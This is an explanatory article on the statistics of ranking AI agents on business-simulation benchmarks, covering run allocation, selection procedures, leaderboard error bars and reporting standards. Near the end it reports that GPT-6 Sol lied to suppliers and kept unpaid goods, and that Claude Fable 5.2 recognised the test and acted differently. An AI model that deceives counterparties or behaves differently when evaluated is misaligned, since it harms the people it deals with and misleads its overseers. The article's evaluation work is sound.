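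The third rule is to compare each model at its own best setting, chosen on separate runs. This suits a claim about what the models can achieve when cost doesn't matter, and B would win in the example. This rule requires the most runs. With five settings, ten selection runs of each and ten fresh runs of the best one, every model needs 60. Researchers should use the same number of selection runs per setting for every model, since a model given more of them is more likely to be tested at its true best setting.

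## How should a limited number of runs be divided among many models?

Researchers should start with a small, equal number of runs for every model, then give the remaining runs to the models that could still be the best. *Business Arena* gave every model ten runs, so 110 of its 150 runs went to models that finished at least $71,000 behind the leader, while first place remained uncertain.

If the published averages and standard deviations are the true ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro would rank first about 73% of the time with ten runs per model. Giving every model five runs and dividing the remaining 75 runs among the top three could raise that to about 91%.

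### Why a full ranking is so hard

Fifteen models make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good and we tested every pair at the 5% level, about five pairs would differ significantly by chance, and 82% of experiments would have at least one false positive. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 105 tests, detecting a given gap with 80% power takes 2.4 times as many runs per model as in a single comparison. If we choose one model in advance and compare only that model with the other 14, it takes 1.8 times as many runs per model as in a single comparison.

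Most ranking errors come from near ties. If the published *Business Arena* figures are accurate, a new set of ten runs per model would put about seven of the 105 pairs in the wrong order. The 23 pairs that are hardest to separate account for about 95% of those expected errors, so extra runs to separate the other 82 would hardly improve the ranking. But resolving every near tie isn't realistic, since separating Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.6 would take about 23,900 runs of each.

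It therefore helps to decide what the runs are for. A shop owner who will use one model only needs to find the best one, or one close to it. A company that wants to test a few candidates further needs a group that probably contains the best. Only someone who cares about the order of lower places, such as seventh and eighth, needs a full ranking, which takes by far the most runs. Simulation researchers have developed methods for the first two aims, called ranking and selection.

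### Making a shortlist

Subset selection finds a group of models that contains the best one with a stated probability. *Let's Do Ranking & Selection* (Nelson, 2022) gives a version that needs only each model's average and standard deviation, with an equal number of runs per model. It drops a model if its average is too far below at least one other model's, measured in standard errors of the difference between the two averages. With 15 models, ten runs each and 95% confidence, the cutoff is about 3.45 standard errors.

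Applying this to the *Business Arena* table leaves five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. If scores are normally distributed, we have 95% confidence that the best model in that market is one of these five.

GPT-5.5 drops out even though its average is higher than Kimi K3's. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 both had steady results, so GPT-5.5 trails Fable 5 by 3.8 standard errors. Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 by more dollars, but its results varied so much that the gap is only 3.0 standard errors, and its true average could still be the highest.

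More runs shorten the list of candidates. In Nelson's example of 100 possible service speeds for a queue, 16 candidates remained after ten runs of each, and seven remained after a hundred. With common random numbers, only three remained after ten runs of each. Nelson warns against adding runs until one candidate remains, because the 95% confidence level applies only if the data are analyzed once.

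### Eliminating models one at a time

A sequential procedure allows for checking the results repeatedly as runs come in. *Selecting the Best System* (Kim and Nelson, 2003) describes one that drops models as soon as they are clearly behind and gives further runs only to those that remain.

The researcher first chooses an indifference zone, δ, which is the smallest gap worth detecting. If the best model leads the next by at least δ, the probability that the procedure picks it, called the probability of correct selection, is at least 1 − α, where α is the accepted error rate.

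The steps are:

1. Run each of the k models n₀ times, for example ten.
2. For every pair of models, calculate S², the variance of the difference between their scores in those initial runs.
3. Drop any model whose average trails a surviving model's by more than the limit below.
4. Run each survivor once more, update the averages and return to step 3, until one model remains.

The limit after r runs of each survivor is:

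h² × S² / (2 × r × δ) − δ/2

with h² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α / (k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1]

If the limit falls below zero, the procedure uses zero. The limit starts high, which protects good models from an unlucky start, and shrinks as runs accumulate. The constant h² increases with the number of models because each added model is another chance to drop the best one by mistake.

For *Business Arena*, let δ be $20,000, α be 5% and n₀ be 10, which makes h² about 18. The next table shows when each model would drop out if the averages stayed at their published values. Here S² is the sum of the two models' variances, its expected value when runs are independent.

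| Models | Runs before elimination |
|---|---|
| GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Max, MiniMax M3, MiniMax M2.5 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 |
| GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 | 13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 |
| Fable 5 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 102 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro would win after 102 runs of its own and 442 runs across all the models. Giving each of the 15 models 102 runs would take 1,530. In practice, the averages would change as runs came in, so the actual total could be much higher or lower.

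In this example, comparison with Fable 5 eliminates most of the weaker models, although Fable 5 isn't the leader. After ten runs, Gemini's results vary so much that a model would have to trail it by about $225,000 to be eliminated, and even MiniMax M2.5 trails it by only $168,000. But MiniMax M2.5 trails Fable 5 by $143,000, which is enough to eliminate it because the limit there is about $77,000.

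Kim and Nelson tested the procedure on five policies for restocking a warehouse. It dropped two policies after the initial ten runs each, a third after 16 and a fourth after 98, using 232 runs in total. Another procedure, which screened the policies only once, used 588 runs, and both chose the cheapest policy.

The procedure also works with common random numbers, because S² comes from differences between scores. Every survivor has the same number of runs, so each round can use a new world that all of them share. Researchers don't have to check after every round. The limit already allows for continuous checking, so running the survivors in batches of five keeps the error rate within α and makes it easier to do runs in parallel.

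### Why a good choice is a better target than the best one

In the example above, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is $19,621, just under the $20,000 minimum set by δ. The guarantee of correct selection therefore doesn't cover this case, and it gives no assurance of how good the chosen model would be.

*Guarantees on the Probability of Good Selection* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) argues that this is a serious weakness. Researchers can't check in advance whether the best model leads by δ, and with many candidates it often won't. A smaller δ would make the guarantee more likely to apply, but it would also require more runs to detect differences the researchers don't care about. With δ at $10,000, separating Gemini from GPT-5.6 Sol would take about 244 rounds instead of 102. The simulation also only approximates a real business, so the best model in it may not be the best outside it.

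Eckman and Henderson recommend guaranteeing a good selection instead. This guarantee requires the chosen model's true average to be within δ of the best with probability 1 − α, however close the leaders are. With δ at $20,000, both Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol would count as good choices here, but Fable 5 would not because it is $24,284 behind.

Eckman and Henderson show that a procedure that eliminates models isn't guaranteed to choose well when several models are close, even if it is good at finding a clear winner. Suppose that three models each have a few runs, the one with the lowest average drops out, and the other two then have so many runs that the better one always wins. If the worst model improves slightly, the best model becomes more likely to finish last in the first round by chance. The second-best model then wins more often, although it hasn't changed.

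As of 2018, nobody had proved that Kim and Nelson's procedure guarantees a good selection, and Eckman and Henderson found that an earlier proof was wrong. They expect that many procedures of this type do provide this guarantee. Until someone proves it, a careful evaluator would announce that Gemini is the best with 95% confidence, provided that it leads by at least $20,000.

Rinott's procedure is simpler and does have a proven guarantee of good selection. It estimates each model's variance from the initial runs and gives the model a total number of runs proportional to that variance divided by δ². Because it ignores the models' average scores, all the remaining runs can be done at once, but a weak model with highly variable results gets as many runs as an equally variable strong one. For that reason, Nelson mentions the option of making a shortlist first and applying Rinott's procedure only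 to the models on it, with the permitted error divided between the two steps.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The procedures above continue until they reach a stated confidence, which may take more runs than are available. If the number of runs is fixed, the goal is to divide them so that the top-ranked model is most likely to be the best one.

Chen, Chen and Kelton, in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation of Indifference-Zone-Selection Procedures*, set out a rule for this. For every model except the leader, the number of runs N is proportional to:

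(standard deviation / gap to the leader)²

The leader's number is:

leader's standard deviation × √(sum of (N / standard deviation)² over the other models)

The first formula gives more runs to models that are close to the leader or have variable results, since those are the ones most likely to end up on the wrong side of it. The leader needs many runs because its average is part of every comparison. Here is the calculation for the top four in *Business Arena*:

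| Model | Standard deviation | Gap to leader | Relative number of runs | Share | Runs out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $66,641 | – | 9.05 | 53% | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $47,185 | $19,621 | 5.78 | 34% | 68 |
| Fable 5 | $34,141 | $24,284 | 1.98 | 12% | 23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $28,321 | $62,536 | 0.21 | 1% | 3 |

For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's value is (47,185 / 19,621)², or 5.78. With standard deviations in thousands of dollars, Gemini 3.1 Pro's value is 66.6 × √((5.78/47.2)² + (1.98/34.1)² + (0.21/28.3)²), or 9.05.

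If these averages and standard deviations are correct, giving each model 50 runs would put the wrong one first about 5% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the unequal division of the same 200 runs.

The rule is less useful when there are very few runs. With a total of 40, or ten per model if split equally, it would give Gemini 3.5 Flash half a run, and nobody could know in advance that so little was enough. Chen and colleagues therefore describe a procedure in which every model first gets the same number of runs, usually between 5 and 20. The researcher then calculates each model's share from the results, assigns about half of the remaining runs accordingly, and repeats this until none are left.

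The example at the start of this section used a simplified version of this procedure. Each of the 15 models gets five runs and the rule divides the other 75, which leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro with 48 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol with 31, Fable 5 with 11 and everyone else with five. The 91% chance of finding the right leader is the best case, because the example calculates the shares from the published averages. Someone working from five runs per model would sometimes give the extra runs to the wrong models. A model that risks bankruptcy may also look steady in its first five runs and get too few extra runs, which is a reason to start with ten per model when the budget allows.

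The rule also gives too many runs to near ties, where the difference hardly matters. If GPT-5.6 Sol trailed Gemini by only $1,000, the two models would get more than 99.9% of the runs. Chen and colleagues fix this by treating every gap smaller than δ as if it were δ. In their version, the leader's number of runs is also proportional to (standard deviation / gap)², where the gap is its lead over second place. In this example, setting δ to $20,000 would leave about 12% of the runs for Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash combined.

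The rule doesn't come with a confidence level. *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, by Branke, Chick and Schmidt, tests methods in which the researcher also estimates the chance of a good selection after each stage and stops once it is high enough. These adaptive methods were the most efficient in a large set of simulated problems with independent, normally distributed scores. A leading elimination procedure in the Kim and Nelson family tended to use more runs than the requested confidence required. But the adaptive stopping rules rely on approximations, so they suit someone who wants to use limited runs efficiently better than someone who needs a strict guarantee.

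Branke and colleagues also measure mistakes by their opportunity cost, which is how much worse the chosen model is than the best one. In *Business Arena*, choosing GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $19,621 per run on average, while choosing MiniMax M2.5 would cost $167,632. The expected loss from picking the wrong leader is about $6,000 with ten runs of every model, and could fall to about $2,000 with the unequal division of the same 150 runs.

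### When some runs cost eight times as much

Runs of different models differ in price, which this section has ignored so far. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol, $476 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Andon Labs' leaderboard page. One run of each costs $1,390, and Astra accounts for 58% of that. These figures assume no caching, so actual bills may be lower.

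To compare two models as precisely as possible for a given amount of money, the number of runs of each should be proportional to:

standard deviation / √(cost per run)

If Astra and GPT-6 Sol have equal standard deviations, the best ratio is √(810/104), or 2.8 runs of GPT-6 Sol for each run of Astra. Six runs of each cost $5,484. For about the same money, five runs of Astra and 14 of GPT-6 Sol measure the gap as precisely as 7.4 runs of each. The saving is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from Astra's five runs, and more runs of GPT-6 Sol can't reduce that part.

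With more than two models, cost per run changes only the leader's formula, which now multiplies each term in the sum by the ratio of that model's cost per run to the leader's. The leader therefore gets fewer runs than under the original rule if it is expensive, and more if it is cheap.

Dropping a model that is clearly behind can save more. Suppose that Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 have each had six runs and there is $8,340 left, enough for another six of each. In Andon Labs' results, Opus 5.5 averaged $6,280 less than Astra. If single runs have a standard deviation of about $2,500, that gap is more than four standard errors, so further Opus runs would add little evidence about which model is best. GPT-6 Sol was only $1,087 behind Astra, so further runs of those two would be more useful.

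The remaining money could buy seven more runs of Astra and 25 more of GPT-6 Sol, for totals of 13 and 31. The variance of the estimated gap between them would then be about a third lower than with 12 runs of each. The standard error would still be about $830, so a true lead of $1,087 would usually remain unproven.

If a cheap model is far behind the leader, running it a hundred more times will give a very precise estimate of its average score but won't help identify the best model, so its low price isn't a reason to keep running it.

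### Is it fair to give some models more runs?

Giving one model 48 runs and another five does not favor the first, because the procedures described here compare averages over all runs, including bankruptcies. Extra runs are as likely to lower a model's average after a lucky start as to raise it after an unlucky one. Developers may object that the model with 48 runs has had more chances, which would be true if the leaderboard published each model's best run.

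Dropping models early slightly biases the results against the models that are dropped. Suppose a model's true average is $100,000, with a standard deviation of $40,000 between runs. After five runs, the researchers drop the model if those runs average less than $100,000 and otherwise give it 15 more.

| First five runs | What happens next | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| Below $100,000 | Dropped | $85,700 |
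| Above $100,000 | 15 more runs | $103,600 |

Each case happens half the time, so over many experiments the published average would be about $94,600, or $5,400 too low. This happens because a model that starts with unlucky runs gets no more runs to offset them, while lucky early runs are averaged with later ones. An eliminated model's published score is therefore a rough estimate that may be too low. If its exact level matters, for example to a developer tracking progress between versions, researchers should measure it with a fresh set of runs whose number doesn't depend on the results.

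Researchers have to fix the rule before the first run, as in a comparison of two models. The rule includes the number of initial runs, δ, the error rate and the budget. With a fixed rule, any model that does well enough in the initial runs gets the extra ones, whoever made it.

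## What should a leaderboard report?

A leaderboard should publish the score of every run and show which models' scores differ by more than chance would explain. The Vending-Bench 2 table is better than most because it gives a ± figure beside each average, but a reader still can't tell whether the model in first place is better than the one in second.

### What does the ± mean?

In September 2026, Andon Labs listed GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515 ± $1,074 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182 ± $2,094, both averaged over five runs. The table doesn't label the ± figures. They could be the standard deviation of single runs or the standard error of the average, and the two readings lead to different conclusions about the $4,333 gap.

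If 1,074 and 2,094 are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap is √((1,074² + 2,094²) / 5). If they are already standard errors, it is √(1,074² + 2,094²).

| Meaning of ± | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | $1,052 | 4.1 | $1,750 to $6,910 |
| Standard error | $2,353 | 1.8 | −$1,430 to $10,100 |

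Under the first reading, Astra is clearly better than Opus 5. Under the second, five runs each are too few to be sure.

The figures seem more likely to be standard errors. Andon Labs labels its error bars as standard errors on *Blueprint-Bench 2*, which tests whether agents can draw floor plans from photographs. Also, single runs of the top ten models would vary by 11 to 42% of their averages if the figures are standard errors, but by only 5 to 19% if they are standard deviations. The first range is closer to the 16 to 38% found for the top six models in *Business Arena*. This evidence is weak because the two simulations differ and a company can use different conventions on different pages.

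### What can six runs support?

Later in September, Andon Labs ran three new models six times each. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, which is $1,087 less than Astra, and Andon Labs gave no ± figure for it. Six runs are too few to tell which model is better. If both have Astra's spread, detecting a true gap of that size with 80% power would take about 16 runs of each under the first reading and 77 under the second.

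The November average that 新智元 reported for Gemini 4 Carbon, the current leader, was only $970 above Astra's. Given how much Astra's results vary between runs, telling the two apart would take at least 20 runs of each.

Andon Labs also reported that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and that a Grok model had beaten the newest Claude Opus for the first time. The next table shows tests of both claims and a third from the same post, assuming each new model's results vary as much as its predecessor's.

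| Statement | Gap | In standard errors, if ± is a standard deviation | If ± is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol made more than GPT-5.6 Sol | $4,809 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5 | $1,947 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.7 made more than Opus 5.5 | $1,302 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

With so few runs, a gap has to exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level. GPT-6 Sol's improvement is significant under both readings, and the other two gaps are significant under neither. If Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were equally good, a gap of $1,947 or more in either direction would occur about 16% of the time under the first reading and half the time under the second.

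All three statements are true of the runs that took place. But most people will read "made less than Opus 5" as "is worse than Opus 5 at this task", and six runs don't support that. The company's second test is another reason for caution, because Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 swapped places. When the three new models competed at one location, Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 over four games and Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930.

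Even the number of runs is unclear for some models. The caption on the blog post's chart describes six runs per model, but the leaderboard lists two of the chart's figures, Astra's $15,515 and Opus 5's $11,182, as averages of five. The discrepancy hardly affects the calculations, but a column showing each model's run count would have prevented it.

### Rank bands

A rank band gives the best and worst places for a model that are consistent with the evidence. It is based on a 95% interval for the difference in score between each pair of models. If the interval excludes zero, the higher-scoring model is clearly ahead. A model's best place is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, and its worst place is the total number of models minus the number clearly behind it.

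Here are the bands for September's top ten, ranked only against one another. The intervals in the third column are calculated by treating ± as a standard error.

| Model | Average | Astra's lead, 95% interval | Band if ± is a standard error | Band if ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – | 1–2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | −$1,400 to $10,100 | 1–10 | 2–5 |
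| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $900 to $8,300 | 2–9 | 2–5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,900 to $9,900 | 2–10 | 2–8 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,900 to $11,000 | 2–10 | 2–10 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $3,700 to $10,700 | 2–10 | 4–10 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $4,200 to $10,500 | 2–10 | 4–10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $3,400 to $11,500 | 2–10 | 4–10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $4,000 to $12,000 | 2–10 | 5–10 |
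| GPT-5.6 Terra | $7,343 | $5,200 to $11,100 | 3–10 | 5–10 |

If ± is a standard error, these runs show that Astra is near the top but give almost no information about the order of the other nine. Opus 5 has the widest band because its results varied the most. The bands are all somewhat too narrow because they aren't corrected for comparing 45 pairs at once.

Bands work better than sorting models into tied groups. Under the standard-error reading, Opus 5 is not clearly different from Astra or GPT-5.6 Terra, yet Astra is clearly ahead of Terra. Separate groups can't show all three facts. The floor-plan leaderboard marks ties only between models whose scores match to three decimals.

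Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie. In *Business Arena*, under the standard-error reading, Astra's interval of $12,533 to $18,496 overlaps Opus 4.7's of $7,658 to $14,215, but the interval for the difference between them excludes zero.

Comparing the printed ± ranges leads to the opposite mistake, treating a difference as decisive when it may not be. Astra's range is $14,441 to $16,589 and Opus 5's is $9,088 to $13,276. If the ± figures are standard errors, the difference between the models isn't statistically significant, even though the ranges are more than $1,000 apart.

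### Mean, median or worst run?

In December 2026, Andon Labs published every result from *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a small test with real money. Three models each started five real online businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 in capital and ran without human help.

| Model | Five results | Mean | Median | Worst | Sales |
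|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | −$18, −$30, −$64, −$81, −$254 | −$89 | −$64 | −$254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | −$95, −$104, −$134, −$177, −$503 | −$203 | −$134 | −$503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | −$130, −$265, −$273, −$303, −$311 | −$256 | −$273 | −$311 | 1 |

Claude has a higher mean and median than Gemini, but its worst result is lower. Because all the results are public, anyone can check whether the order of the means could be due to chance. Claude's mean lead over Gemini is $54 with a standard error of $83, so it could easily be luck. Astra's lead over Gemini is about three standard errors.

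Astra came first without selling anything, mostly because it spent little. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model, so a leaderboard like this should include a do-nothing agent for comparison.

The next table adds an invented model, U, to the invented models P, Q and R from the first section. U does well in four runs and goes bankrupt in one. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five balances.

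| Model | Five final balances | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median | Worst run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $4,000, $7,000, $8,000, $9,000, $12,000 | $8,000 | $7,529 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 0 of 5 |
| Q | $7,200, $7,400, $7,500, $7,600, $7,800 | $7,500 | $7,497 | $7,500 | $7,200 | 0 of 5 |
| R | $3,000, $3,500, $4,500, $5,000, $28,000 | $8,800 | $5,809 | $4,500 | $3,000 | 0 of 5 |
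| U | $0, $9,000, $10,000, $10,500, $11,000 | $8,100 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | 1 of 5 |

R has the best arithmetic mean, P the best geometric mean, U the best median and Q the best worst run. A developer who chooses the summary statistic after seeing the results can put any of the four first, so benchmark designers should name the main statistic in advance.

The Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard lets readers switch between the arithmetic and geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the better default because every run starts again with $500, so the runs resemble many vending machines with one owner. The geometric mean suits someone who reinvests everything from each run in the next, since one disaster then wipes out all earlier gains.

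Bankruptcies also make the geometric mean hard to use. A single zero balance makes the mean zero, and replacing that zero with a small number makes the result depend on the number chosen. Counting U's bankrupt run as $1 gives a geometric mean of about $1,600, while counting it as $100 gives about $4,000. If any balance is negative, the geometric mean has no sensible value.

The median hides rare disasters, as U shows. The worst run reveals them, but it tends to get worse as a model gets more runs. With normally distributed scores, the worst of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of fifty is 2.25 below. If a leaderboard gives its leading models extra runs, it shouldn't compare their worst runs with those of models that had only five. Bankruptcy counts don't have this bias, but they are imprecise. One bankruptcy in five runs is compatible with a true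 rate from under 1% to about 72%.

For a business simulation, a sensible choice is to rank by the arithmetic mean and show the worst run and the number of bankruptcies beside it. A sentence explaining the worst run is often more useful than another statistic. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* describes a run in which the model sent over $9,000 to a supplier for an expensive "membership". A $9,000 loss would lower a five-run average by $1,800, but the average wouldn't show whether the model had been slightly worse all year or had been cheated once.

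A leaderboard should also report how much scores vary between runs. According to The Decoder, Backlund and Petersson would consider the original Vending-Bench saturated only when models reach a high net worth with minimal variance between runs.

### Success-or-failure tasks

Many agent benchmarks score each task as a success or a failure, and then three related measures are useful. pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeded in c of m attempts at a task, the estimates that Bjarnason and colleagues use are:

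pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of m. If an agent succeeds in six of ten attempts, its pass@1 is 60%. The ten attempts form C(10, 2) = 45 pairs. Both attempts succeed in 15 pairs, so pass^2 is 33%. Both fail in six pairs, so at least one succeeds in the other 39, and pass@2 is 87%.

The benchmark's score is the average of these values over all tasks. Averaging the tasks' success rates first and then raising the result to a power gives the wrong answer. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent running Devstral-2 that had a pass@1 of 63.5%. Raising that to the fifth power gives about 10%, but the measured pass^5 was 49.1%, because the agent solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

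Pass@1 alone can't show how dependable an agent is. Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks, and another has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass^5, the chance of solving a task in all five runs, is 50% for the first agent and about 3% for the second.

LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* describes Microsoft's Thinkingbox benchmark, in which agents attempted each of 507 business software workflows 20 times. The strongest model had a pass@1 of 65.36% and a pass^20 of 25.25%, so it succeeded on all 20 attempts for only about 128 workflows. A company that wants to automate one workflow needs to know whether it is among those 128, which is a reason to publish results for each task.

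A leaderboard should not report consistency alone, because an agent can fail consistently. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on simulated airline customer service by how similar their repeated runs are. An agent with 32.1% accuracy ranks fourth, ahead of agents with 72.3% and 78.5%. pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

These measures can apply to a business simulation if the benchmark sets a pass mark before testing. In *Business Arena*, a natural pass mark is finishing with at least the starting $80,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average, did so in nine of ten runs, so its pass^5 is C(9, 5) / C(10, 5), or 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked second, never lost money, so its pass^5 is 100%. Someone who opens five shops and can't afford a loss in any of them might therefore prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, although one bad run in ten is weak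 evidence that the two models really differ.

### What to publish

| Item | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Every run's score | They can calculate any summary, and see whether one run produced the average. |
| Number of runs of each model | The uncertainty of an average depends on it. |
| World seed of each run | They can compare models world by world and see how many worlds the result covers. |
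| Model version, harness version and run dates | Any of these can change the score while the model's name stays the same. |
| Effort setting and how it was chosen | The best of several settings looks better than it is. |
| Cost per run, including retries | A higher score may simply have cost more. |
| Meaning of every ± or interval | A standard deviation and a standard error lead to different conclusions. |
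| Stopping rule | Adding runs until the result looks good creates false winners. |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | Leaving out failures raises the average. |
| Rule violations and how they were scored | Runs that broke the rules can be among the highest scores. |

A leaderboard can withhold secret seeds until a round of testing closes, as the football benchmark does. The other items don't need to be withheld, and much of the table would fit in one file with a row per run.

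The label on an interval should also include what counts as one observation. In the floor-plan test, an agent works through 50 apartments one after another and carries its notes from each to the next. An early idea, good or bad, can affect all the later plans, so a standard error calculated as if the 50 results were independent would probably be too small.

Exclusions matter in charts as well as in averages. Andon Labs fits straight lines through the record-setting models from China and from Western countries, using only profitable models, and projects that the lines will cross in October 2027. The R² values are high (0.98 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) partly because a series of records can only rise, so a rising line will usually fit it well. Each record also partly reflects luck, since it is an average of only a few runs, so the projected date should be reported with an interval,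 just as the scores should.

A leaderboard should note some conduct even when it breaks no benchmark rule. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods it had never paid for, while GPT-6 Astra never lied. Since the runs don't show which of the two earns more, a buyer could reasonably choose between them based on their conduct.

A benchmark should also report signs that a model recognized the test. According to 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the benchmark's published paper during its runs, suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were set-ups, and placed only small orders. Andon Labs attributes only part of the model's low score to this caution, but a model that suspects a test may behave differently in a real shop.

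One leaderboard for short programming tasks already publishes several of these items. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 the same score, 58 of 63 runs, and listed their total cost ($75 and $120, respectively) and median time (5.4 and 9.7 minutes). Ruby on Rails (2026), which hosts the leaderboard, states that every model ran at its provider's default effort. Readers can use the cost and time to choose between two models with the same score.

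### How common is good reporting?

*Measuring what Matters*, by Bean and colleagues (2025), reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Only 16% of the benchmarks used any statistical test on their scores, according to LayerLens, which sells software for testing AI systems.

The figure covers language-model benchmarks in general, many of them sets of short questions, so it isn't an estimate for long-horizon agents. A paper can also report useful intervals without a formal test, or run a test that wrongly treats dependent results as independent.

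Business simulations still commonly use three runs per model. *YC-Bench*, in which agents run a simulated startup for a year, tested 12 models on three seeds each. *MerchantBench*, which simulates a year of online retail, used 48 runs for eight models in two harnesses, or three per model-harness pair if the runs were divided equally. Three runs can be enough to detect a very large gap, but they are too few to estimate the standard deviation with much precision.

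### When more runs cost too much

A run of Astra costs $810, so few people will pay for 77 of them to settle one comparison. But once the runs exist, reporting nearly everything in the list above costs almost nothing. Someone already has the five balances behind each Vending-Bench 2 average, and publishing them would show what ± means.

A team with a small budget can also make smaller claims. A single run can prove that a behavior is possible. If a model lies to a supplier in one run, it can lie to suppliers, though one run doesn't show how often. Five runs of each model can support a claim about a large gap. With Astra's spread and the standard-error reading, they have 80% power to detect a difference of almost $5,000. For smaller gaps, the headline often has to change from "Grok 4.7 beats the newest Claude Opus" to "Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 finished too close to separate in six runs each".

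Small teams are at a disadvantage because confident headlines get more attention than cautious ones. A leaderboard can reduce this disadvantage by calculating rank bands the same way for every model, so that a model with three lucky runs gets a wide band instead of first place.

Good records also let teams share the cost of a benchmark by pooling their runs. Suppose five groups each run the same model version five times, with the same harness and effort setting and on different seeds from the same simulator. The average of all 25 runs then has a standard error less than half that of any one group's average. This works only if every group publishes all its runs, because a pool of each group's favorite results would be worse than five ordinary runs.
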